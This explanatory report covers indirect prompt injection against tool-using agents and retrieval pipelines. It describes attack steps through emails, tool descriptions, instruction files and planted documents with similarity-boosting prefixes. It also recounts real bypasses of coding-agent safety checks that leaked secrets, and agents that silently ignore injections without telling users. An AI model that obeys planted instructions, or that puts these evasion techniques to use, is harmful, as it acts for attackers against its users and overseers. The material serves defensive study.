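# Threat models for AI agents that use tools, retrieve documents and run code: how injected inputs hijack them and which boundaries are proposed

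## Agents, injected instructions and threat models: the background

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It can request actions, such as running a search or sending an email, and it receives their results before choosing the next one. Much of the text an agent reads, including web pages, incoming mail, shared documents and published code, comes from people other than its user, and some of them are hostile. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. The attack is called an indirect prompt injection if the instructions are in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. The agent is hijacked if the attack works and it acts for the attacker instead of the user.

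*ATrust* (2026), a paper on one of the proposed defences, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, placed indirect prompt injection first among the threats to agents in 2026. Hijacking is possible because of the way the loop feeds text to the model, so an attacker doesn't need to steal a password or crash a program.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To give it tools, developers describe each one in the model's input, listing its name, purpose and arguments. The model can then answer in plain language or produce a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application around the model decides whether to carry out the request. This application, called the harness, is ordinary software that builds the model's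 input, executes its tool calls and holds the permissions.

The loop starts when the harness assembles the context, the single text that the model reads at each step, from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model then outputs a tool call. The harness runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a tool call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, adds an optional document search before the model responds and an optional stage of written reasoning.

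Costa and colleagues also put the loop into symbols. Write *h* for the history of messages, *F* for the set of tools and *d* for the state of the world that the tools can reach. The model *M* and a tool *f* are then two functions:

$$M(h, F) = \text{a tool call or a final answer} \qquad f(d, args) = (d', res)$$

A tool takes the state and some arguments, and returns a changed state and a result, *res*. The result is added to *h*, and the model's next action depends on all of *h*. But *d* contains mailboxes, websites and shared folders, so outsiders wrote part of it, and their text can enter *h* through *res* and affect the next tool call. Often the user wants this dependence. In one sample task that Costa and colleagues trace, the user asks the agent to look up a hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. No agent can do that without making the reservation depend on text from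 a review site.

*AGATE* (2026), another defence paper, divides a deployment into three layers: the model's context, the harness, and the host's assets (the files, credentials, processes and outside destinations that an action can affect). It measures security by changes to the assets. By that measure, an alarming tool call does no harm until the harness runs it.

### One sequence for every speaker

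The history is a list of messages, each with a role. System messages carry the developer's instructions, user messages carry the task, assistant messages hold the model's output, including tool calls, and tool messages hold the results of those calls. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, adds a separate developer role. When messages conflict, it gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), such rankings are meant to give each role a level of privilege, so that the model uses a tool's output as information but never follows it as instructions.

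Before each step, software converts this list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, with special markers to show where each message begins and what role it has. *Chat templates*, a Hugging Face guide for developers, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". OpenAI's documentation gives an example. A system message gives the date, a developer message specifies a friendly tone and describes some weather tools, and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a line of reasoning and a tool call containing the city's name. The tool returns two values, sunny and 20 degrees. Software then feeds everything from the date to the temperature back into the model as one string, which ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

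The two weather values are harmless, but if the tool had been a mail reader, the same slot would have held whatever the sender chose to write, a few tokens away from the user's question.

The model therefore has to apply the ranking of roles from its training each time it reads, and the harness does not check it. Ye and colleagues found that models infer a text's role more from how it sounds than from its marker, and developers have tried several ways to teach models the distinction through training or formatting. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the usual fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. In an SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop this completely with parameterised queries, which pass the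 visitor's text separately from the command so that the database never interprets it as one. A language model has no such separate channel and predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

### Three architectures

A tool-use agent is the general form of the loop. Its tools connect to outside services such as mail, calendars, payments and customer records, and the model chooses each call after reading the previous result. The harness holds the credentials for those services, so a call runs with the authority of the user or the company, regardless of what text led the model to make it.

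Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipelines answer questions using a store of documents. Software first splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a query arrives, a retriever embeds it in the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the model's context. The reference design in *SoK*, a survey of the attack surface of AI agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), includes such a retriever. A plain pipeline doesn't need the model to call tools, because a similarity search selects what the model reads. The user may never see the selected passages.

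In the third architecture, the model writes programs or shell commands and the harness runs them, normally in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system services the code can reach. The program's output and error messages return to the context like any other tool result. Unlike a mail tool, which can do only a few things, an interpreter can do anything its sandbox permits, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before running it.

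Products mix the three freely. A coding assistant searches a repository, reads its documentation and runs its tests within a single task.

### From direct to indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the early cases, the attacker was the user, who typed text that overrode the developer's instructions, for example to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. This is called direct injection, and it usually targets the developer or the company that runs the service.

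Indirect prompt injection entered the literature in February 2023 with *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023). ChatGPT was a few months old, and companies were hurrying to connect chatbots to search engines, plugins and office software. Greshake and colleagues showed that someone other than the user could prompt a model by placing instructions in sources that an application was likely to retrieve. Until then, it had generally been assumed that the user does the prompting. The attacks worked against the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and the team's own test applications. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and text on that page steered it even when the text was invisible to a human visitor.

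Greshake and colleagues grouped injections by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can put it where a search will find it, such as a website, a social media post or a code repository, or email it directly to the victim. Victims can also inject it themselves by copying a passage from the attacker's page and pasting it into a chat. The first injection can be very short, since it may only tell the model to fetch a longer one. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and expected attackers to use injection for data theft, fraud and self-spreading messages. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that these attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they would succeed.

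Research has since moved towards indirect injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern indirect injection and 17 direct injection. Thirty of the 37 describe attacks on the integrity of the system's behaviour, mostly by hijacking its goal or actions. An example from David C's article shows how little access an attacker needs. A recruiter's software asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and a candidate with no direct access to that software hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

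Wang and colleagues identify a further kind of injection, supply-chain injection, in which the payload is in training data or a retrieval store. This overlaps with indirect injection, because a company's document store may well contain files from outside. For security purposes, any text that an outsider could have written or altered is untrusted, whichever tool delivers it.

### The confused deputy

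The problem AI agents face has had a name in computer security since at least 1988, when Norm Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*. The essay tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

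Hardy says the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. Checking file names would not have helped much, since users had good reasons to write to other directories and someone would have had to revise the compiler for every new sensitive file. Hardy proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

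An agent is a deputy in the same position because it has access to a mailbox or a payment key and reads text from people who don't. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces the confusion to harnesses that check only whether the requested tool exists and the arguments have the right type. A payout to the attacker's account passes both checks, so the model has in effect both chosen the action and authorised it.

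An indirect injection differs from the Tymshare case in two ways. At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also misused it, while in an indirect injection the user is honest and a third party misuses the deputy through text it reads. A compiler also follows fixed code that engineers can repair, but they can't repair a language model in the same way. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can lower the risk and limit the damage, but should not use a model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

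### What a threat model contains

The harm an injection can do depends on who the attacker is and what the agent can access, so security engineers start by writing a threat model. It lists the assets that need protection, the adversaries and what they control, the entry points where their input arrives, and the parts of the system assumed to be sound. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, which makes it a good place for a check. The trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break the security of the whole system. Engineers try to keep it small because every component in it has to work.

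For agents, these lists are long. *Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a design for the software layer on which agents run. Its assets include the file system, the shell, credentials, budgets and the records needed to explain an incident afterwards. Its adversary may control repository files, retrieved documents, tool results and even the model's output. Its trusted computing base includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the operating system and the human operator when they approve a request. Other authors set the trust boundary differently, especially in how they treat the model itself.

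An adversary may also be able to observe what an agent does. Costa and colleagues assume that outsiders can see the effects of some tool calls, including web searches, which can show up in the visited site's analytics. A tool that only reads can therefore still send private data to a place the attacker can see, which security engineers call exfiltration.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five classes of adversary:

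- An external attacker has no special access and approaches the agent through public channels, as an ordinary user would. Direct injection belongs here.
- A malicious content provider controls some of the data that the agent might read, such as a web page, a PDF or the responses of an outside service, and need not be a user of the agent at all.
- A supply-chain attacker tampers with components that the agent depends on, for instance a plugin, a software package or a model file.
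- An insider or developer has direct access to the configuration, prompts, secrets or documents. This class covers carelessness as well as malice.
- A compromised service is one that the agent has reason to trust, such as a mail account or a database, after an attacker has taken it over.

The classes overlap. The same false instruction might reach an agent in a stranger's email or in a message from a colleague's hijacked account, and a filter that accepts anything from known senders would block only the stranger's email.

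Malicious content providers carry out most indirect injections and most of the attacks in the following sections. Mellafe Zuvic describes this adversary as one that "controls content, not code". Code here means the agent's own software, so the attacker cannot alter the harness, the tools or the rules that govern them. A source file in the attacker's public repository still counts as content. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes that the user is trustworthy, that outside providers are not, and that the agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it has no aims against its user but may mistake planted text for an instruction.

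### An office assistant

An imaginary office assistant can illustrate all three architectures. It has tools to search the company's documents, read an employee's mail, run Python in a sandbox and send mail. The employee asks it to summarise the recent messages and documents on Project X, add up the costs and send the result to a manager. This request is a slightly longer version of an example used by Costa and colleagues.

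The harness puts the system prompt, the four tool descriptions and the request into the context. The model calls the document search, which returns passages from the store. It opens the mailbox, which adds the text of several messages to the context. It writes a short program to total the figures, and the sandbox returns a number. Finally, it drafts the summary and calls the mail sender with the manager's address. By then the context holds both confidential documents and messages that anyone could have sent to the employee, and the next call can send text outside the organization.

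| Part of the assistant | Who can write what enters the context | What can leave through it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The company's developers | Nothing |
| The request | The employee, including anything pasted from elsewhere | Nothing |
| Document search | Staff, and the suppliers or customers whose files staff have saved | Nothing, if the index is internal |
| Mail reader | Anyone who knows the address | Nothing, if it does not load remote images or links |
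| Python | The authors of any data file or package that the program uses | Whatever the sandbox holds, if it has network access |
| Mail sender | Mail servers, through error notices | Anything in the context, to any address |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a measure for layouts like this one, the privilege-escalation distance. Draw the stages of the system as a graph *G*, with an arrow wherever one stage can influence the next. Let *U* be the untrusted inputs and Π the privileged actions. The distance is the length of the shortest path from any input in *U* to any action in Π:

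$$\mathrm{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

For the office assistant, the distance is three arrows: from a stranger's message to the context, from the context to the model's tool call, and from the tool call to an outgoing email. A check on outgoing mail would add a fourth. Every arrow counts equally unless the analyst assigns weights, so a filter that misses half of all attacks adds as much distance as one that misses none.

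## Tool-use agents: how a tool result redirects the next action

A user asks an agent to check the five latest emails and reply to them. One of the five comes from an attacker. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, use this request in a benchmark that attacks an agent through live email, chat and web accounts. The attack takes five steps:

1. The attacker sends an email that presents an unauthorised action, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox to an outside address, as an approved company procedure. This requires only the victim's email address.
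2. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns the five messages. The tool is working correctly, since its job is to return whatever is in the mailbox.
3. The harness appends the messages to the context under the role for tool results.
4. The model reads the whole context and proposes its next call. If the attack works, this is a call to the mail sender, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the private summary as the body.
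5. The harness finds that the tool exists and the arguments have the right form, and sends the email with the user's credentials.

Removing the mail-sending tool would have made the task impossible, because the user wanted replies. The attacker supplied only the tool's arguments. At step 5, an ordinary harness has a recipient and a body, but no record of whether the recipient came from the user or from a stranger's email.

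Zhao and colleagues write the context at step *t* as four parts, which come from the developer, the user, the agent's own earlier output and the environment:

$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\ C_{\text{user}},\ C_{\text{agent},t},\ C_{\text{env},t})$$

Outsiders can write only to the last part, but the harness merges all four into one text before the model reads it. An injection also stays in the context, so it can affect the agent's calls long after the model first reads it.

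Microsoft (2026) found an attack that used several tool calls in a row against a copy of a large open-source documentation project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Whenever someone opened an issue (a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature), an agent tried to resolve it. The agent could search the repository, read its files and open a pull request (a proposed change for a maintainer to accept). The attacker couldn't edit the repository but could open an issue, and wrote one that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent followed the request. It found a documentation page, read it and proposed a new version with an invisible element. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the page would have stolen its visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to find out which injections worked.

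### Tool descriptions and skill files

Tool descriptions enter an agent's context before the user has asked for anything, whereas an email can hijack the agent only after a tool has returned it. Many agents get their tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The harness requests a list of tools from an MCP server and copies their descriptions into the context, so the server's operator writes part of the context for every task. The operator can also change a description after the user has approved the tool.

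In MCP tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions in a tool's description. The attack can work even if the model never calls that tool, because the model reads all the descriptions when choosing which tool to use. For example, a currency converter's description could affect how the model uses an uncompromised mail tool from another supplier.

Skill files carry a similar risk. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of work, such as preparing a software release, and the harness gives them to the model as guidance. Coding agents also load instruction files from the project they are working on. Developers can train a model to treat tool results purely as information, but they can't do the same for these files, because the model is supposed to follow them.

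Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, gave coding tasks to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and added the same harmful instruction to either a tool description or the project's files. When the instruction was at the end of the tool description, it succeeded in 67% to 100% of runs for each of six harmful goals, which included copying a system file and writing insecure database code. When it was in the README, the file that introduces the project, it succeeded in 86% and 79% of runs for two of those goals, 17% for another and none for the other three. The test covered one model and one tool, a command runner that a coding agent can hardly avoid using.

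Poisoning a description is a supply-chain attack, because the attacker has to control or tamper with something the victim installs. Imitating a skill file is easier. One technique in LivePI uses an ordinary email or document that presents the attacker's goal as a rule from a skill.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Many researchers compare agents or defences by measuring how often injections succeed in AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a bank, a travel service, a Slack workspace and an office suite with mail, calendar and files. Each test combines a legitimate user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal, such as redirecting a recurring payment or forwarding a security code. The simulated data have slots for the attacker's text, including a hotel review, a calendar invitation and the memo line of an incoming bank transfer.

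After each run, scripts check whether the agent completed the user task and whether it carried out the injection task. The share of user tasks completed is the agent's utility, and the share of injection tasks carried out is the attack success rate. Researchers also measure utility without any attack, to see how much an injection or a defence reduces it. Both scores are necessary because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Checking both tasks in each run also identifies the attacks that a user is least likely to notice, in which the agent completes both tasks.

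The scripts always score the same behavior the same way, which makes results easy to compare, but they detect only the harms they check for. If an agent reads an injection, ignores the injection's main goal and leaks other data, the scripts count the attack as a failure.

### LivePI: attacks through live accounts

A simulated mailbox has no real login, delivery or chat server, so tests on it miss faults in those parts that can also let an attacker in. Zhao and colleagues therefore installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a rented server. They gave it test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a web browser, a folder of invented personal files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker's five goals were to email out wallet files, switch off the firewall and automatic updates, run an unknown script, forward a summary of the inbox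 and transfer cryptocurrency.

Of the 169 test cases, 150 combined ten styles of injection with the five goals for each of three channels: email, a to-do file on the server and a web tutorial. Some styles forged a trail of approvals, and others hid the goal at the end of an ordinary checklist. Another 15 cases were messages in group chats, and four used a code repository whose harmful code ran when the agent installed or imported it. A language model judged each run, and the team also checked for real effects such as sent emails and wallet transactions. An attack counted as a success only if the injected content had influenced the run and the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

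| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | To-do file (50) | Code repository (4) | Web tutorial (50) | All 169 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |

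The group-chat result comes mainly from the harness. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it gave the user role to messages from any group member, while it marked emails and files as tool results. Although OpenClaw restricted some tools to the owner, the model had no reliable way to tell a stranger's message from the owner's. This is arguably more a failure to authenticate the speaker than an indirect injection, since the attacker addressed the agent openly.

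The group chats account for 15 of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. In the other 154 cases, attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 20% of the time against GPT-5.3-Codex. A better model therefore helped a great deal when the harness labelled text correctly, but made no difference in the group chats, where the harness mislabelled it.

The to-do file is a harder case than an email. The user asked the agent to complete the items on the list in order, so following the file was the task, and the agent had to notice that one item didn't belong.

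Zhao and colleagues note that they report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and that four repository cases are too few for a precise rate. The judge was GPT-5.3, from the same family as one of the tested models. The team also chose its ten injection styles from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs, so the rates reflect fairly effective ready-made attacks and are a poor guide to the average injection an agent will meet.

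#### The two-layer defence

The team then added two layers of protection to the agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex. The first layer searches incoming text for typical injection patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads it. The second layer examines each tool call before the harness executes it. Fixed rules allow the call, block it or send it to a person for review, based on the tool, its arguments, any warnings from the first layer and whether suspicious content has entered the session. The team used a set of general rules and wrote seven more for this agent, covering assets such as the wallet.

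With both layers in place, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. The team also ran 123 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, PinchBench, to see how much the defence would disrupt normal work. The agent made 899 tool calls, and the rules sent eight of them for review and blocked one.

Both results make the defence look better than it is. Its designers knew the five malicious goals when they wrote the rules, and they reran their existing attacks without adapting them to the defence. Many of the tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside the special rules, so a company with more to protect would probably see more interruptions. Zhao and colleagues say that the defence is specific to their benchmark, and they don't claim that it offers general protection. The defence's second layer belongs to a larger family of permission checks on tool calls.

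### Where the injection is placed

LivePI shows large differences between channels, but the user's request changed with the channel too, so it can't show how much the location itself mattered. Guo and colleagues kept the injected text the same and varied its location. They built 30 long tasks in three areas (coding, tool use and office workflow), with the tool-use area including tasks from AgentDojo. The tasks took agents through 36 places where an attacker might leave text, and the team tried each injection at the start, middle and end of a place. Each of the 24 harmful goals had a script to check the outcome.

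An agent can't obey a file that it never opens. Guo and colleagues therefore counted only the runs in which the agent had read the injection. For a location ℓ, they calculated

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\ell) = \Pr(\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{agent read the injection},\ \ell)$$

The adjustment matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro because it opened the README and to-do files in under 5% of its coding runs, so a simple count would have made those files look almost harmless.

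| Model | Tool use | Coding | Office workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.2% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | not tested | not tested |

Where an instruction appeared clearly affected how often the vulnerable models obeyed it. GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction in a README or to-do file 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. This is understandable, since programmers write README files to tell readers what to do. Guo and colleagues call the pattern a "trust region effect", but add that they measured behaviour and have no direct evidence of what the model trusts.

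The weakest channel varies from agent to agent. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o followed 55% to 64% of injections in web pages and reviews, but only 19% to 36% of those in emails. In LivePI, four of the five models were more vulnerable to email than to the web tutorial. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, and Guo and colleagues found that the order changed from one model to another. A company therefore can't safely exempt a channel from checks just because it scored well in someone else's test.

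Position within a text also mattered in the tool-use tasks, where injections succeeded 51.2% of the time at the end and 39.5% at the start. It made almost no difference in the coding tasks. Injections succeeded more often in short coding tasks (23.8%) than in long ones (10.7%). To check whether reading order explained the differences between places, the team ran one office task in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 runs, and found that order had little effect.

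When an attack failed, the agent usually ignored the injection and carried on with its task. GPT-5.4 did this in 66.8% of failed attacks and explicitly rejected the injection in the other 33.2%. GPT-4o explicitly rejected it in only 0.7%. If an agent ignores an injection without reporting it, the user never learns that someone attempted an attack.

The near-zero rates in the table are for a single fixed text, and a better text can raise them. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write injections and choose where to put them, rewarding it when its attacks worked on GPT-4o. When they tried its injections on GPT-5.4 in 30 new situations, a third succeeded. Three standard templates failed every time, even in the same locations. GPT-5.4 completed as much of the user's work as it did without an attack.

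The successful text imitated a new message from the user and repeated the user's real request around the harmful one. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's role largely from how it sounds. Guo and colleagues didn't test the trained attacker on GPT-5.6 or the Claude models, so it's unclear how well those models, which appeared immune, would resist an attack designed for them.

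### How approved steps combined to leak secrets

Even a careful check on each tool call can miss an attack spread over several steps. Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, showed this in July 2026 with coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Many software projects run such agents automatically, with nobody watching each step. When someone opens an issue or a pull request, GitHub starts the agent on a temporary machine, which often holds access keys for the project and the AI service.

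Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the basic sequence. An outsider opens a pull request whose description is a neat bug report. The agent reads the report and takes some commands from it. The harness approves the commands because they look safe. The workflow then posts their output in the public discussion by default. In Anthropic's case, this exposed secrets. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged told Help Net Security. A command that only reads a file is harmless as long as its output stays private, but the check on the command didn't cover where the output would go.

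Meged tested the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, so the vendors couldn't blame careless customers. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, recounts three rounds with Anthropic's Claude Code, each of which began after the company had fixed the previous problem:

- First, a command passed 23 security checks because the checking code treated one of its options as harmless text. The program that received the command treated the same option as the name of another program to run.
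- Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line. Meged got secrets out through reading commands that the harness approved automatically.
- In the last round, Meged sent the secrets out through public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agent never contacted a server that belonged to the attacker.

Anthropic paid a reward for the findings in each round. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company eventually registered the problem as CVE-2026-54316 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Meged thinks the fixes were competent, but argues that separate rewards encouraged the company to treat each bypass as resolved while the underlying weakness remained.

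Microsoft had found a related gap in the same product. When outsiders could start the agent, Anthropic ran the agent's command-line tool in an isolated environment without the secret keys, but the file-reading tool ran outside it and could reach them. In a laboratory test, Microsoft's injection presented the job as a compliance review and got the model to alter the key before printing it, so GitHub's automatic scanner for leaked keys didn't recognise it. Microsoft reported the problem on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5.

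Google published its response in April 2026, before Meged's public account. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the flaws in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the maximum severity score of 10.0 and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the configuration files in the folder it was working on, even if an outsider had submitted them. In a mode that skips requests for approval, it also ignored the detailed list of permitted commands, so it could run any command even if the operator had allowed only a single harmless one. Google's update makes the agent apply the list and requires operators to mark a folder as trusted. The change breaks some existing workflows.

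In OpenAI's Codex, the weak point was an instruction file, AGENTS.md. The workflow ran the agent twice in the same workspace. An attacker could get the first run to write instructions into the file, and the second run, which had more privileges, loaded them as trusted guidance. OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs and documented the file as an untrusted input. (Files can do even more damage if the host machine later executes them.)

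Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities, but Underhill warns that organisations with their own similar workflows may still be exposed. Meged's company sells security testing, so it has an interest in dramatic findings, but Google's advisory and Anthropic's CVE number confirm that the flaws were real. Meged recommends that a harness repeat its checks whenever one component uses something another has approved, because a label such as "read-only" may no longer be true there. Microsoft's simpler precaution is to keep any single workflow from combining access to untrusted text, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

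### Injections on the open web

Researchers wrote most of the attacks described so far. To find out what other people are trying, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, and published its findings in April 2026. It first used software to look for phrases typical of injections, but most matches were false alarms, such as articles that explain prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

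Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for AI systems to change their tone. Other site owners wanted to influence summaries of their pages, promote their businesses or keep AI agents away. Google found a small number that tried to steal data, and some that tried to delete the files on a user's machine. These were mostly crude and looked like experiments by individual site owners, without the more advanced methods that researchers had already published.

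The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the underlying counts, so the scale of the increase is hard to judge. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases will miss injections that avoid them. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents can now do more for an attacker and AI has made attacks cheaper to prepare.

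In the same week, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten examples from live websites. One specified a $5,000 PayPal payment, one asked for a secret key and one aimed to delete files. Nine of the ten were invisible to an ordinary visitor, usually because the text was in a hidden part of the page's code or in a tiny, nearly transparent font. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* notes that several were fairly innocuous. One asked AI systems to credit the site's author and recommend the author's consulting services.

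Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Sewani suspects organised tools because several sites used similar templates, but this is weak evidence, since pranksters also copy from each other. The examples are only attempts, and Sewani doesn't identify any agent that obeyed them.

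Targeted attacks have done more damage. In February 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, attackers put an injection in the title of an issue for Cline, a coding tool whose developers used a Claude-based agent to sort incoming issues. The attackers obtained the token for publishing Cline and released their own version, which within eight hours had installed OpenClaw on roughly 4,000 developers' systems without their permission. Later that month, an automated attacker tried to inject instructions into another project's Claude-based code reviewer through a configuration file, but Claude recognised the attempt and refused.

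## Retrieval pipelines: how a planted document is retrieved and obeyed

A tool-use agent opens a particular inbox or file and reads whatever is in it, but a retrieval pipeline searches a store that may hold millions of passages. A document that an attacker plants there has no effect unless the search returns it, but it can stay in the store for months and affect every user who asks a matching question.

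*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies that appeared up to April 2026. Of these, 64 mainly describe attacks, and in 42 of those the attack begins by planting content in the retrieval store.

### From a document to the context

In the first step, ingestion, software collects documents from shared drives, mailboxes, wikis and websites into a store, so anyone who can write to one of those sources can write to the store.

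The software then splits each document into chunks. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method of capping the number of words or tokens in a chunk and choosing the cap by trying several values on sample questions. An outsider who writes a document doesn't know where the software will split it.

The operator chooses the model that computes each chunk's embedding, and a vendor often runs that model. Some systems also index the chunk's words for keyword search. Outsiders can normally affect an embedding only through the chunk's text, although Xu and colleagues list a few attacks that tamper with the retriever itself.

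The search then returns the *k* chunks closest to the question, and researchers usually set *k* to 5 or 10. The user writes the question, but an agent may rephrase it before searching.

Finally, the harness inserts these chunks into the developer's template, where an attacker's chunk can appear between identically formatted chunks from the company's own files.

### The two conditions

A planted passage must rank among the top *k*, and the model must then follow or believe it. The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

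$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{effective} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Chang, Bao and colleagues point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) that most earlier studies of indirect injection measured only the second factor, because they made sure the model would read the planted text. The email cases in LivePI also worked this way, since the user asked for the latest messages.

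The first factor depends on similarity scores. Many systems use cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. For a question *q* and a passage *p* with embeddings *E(q)* and *E(p)*, it is

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, p) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(p)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(p) \rVert}$$

If a retriever adds the *k* highest-scoring passages to the context, a single planted passage gets in when it scores higher than the *k*th-best clean passage. Suppose *k* is 5 and the five best clean passages for a question about travel expenses score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.64. A planted instruction about something else scores −0.1, so it isn't retrieved. If the attacker adds a few words that raise its score to 0.76, it ranks third and replaces the passage that scored 0.64. Suppose the planted passage is retrieved for 90% of the ways users phrase the question, and the model follows the instruction 40% of the time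 when the passage is in its context. The attack then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases.

The scores of −0.1, 0.76 and 0.64 are realistic because Chang and colleagues measured similar values, though in separate tests. They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one document containing an instruction. On its own, that document never reached the top five results.

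They then added a short prefix to each planted text, solely to raise its similarity to the question. A program finds the prefix by generating many candidates, scoring them with the embedding model and concentrating on the best ones. The attacker needs no access to the store's contents or the model's internals. With prefixes of five to ten tokens, the planted document reached the top five results almost every time in seven of the collections. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens, and the rate there typically exceeded 80%. A prefix cost as little as 21 cents per question.

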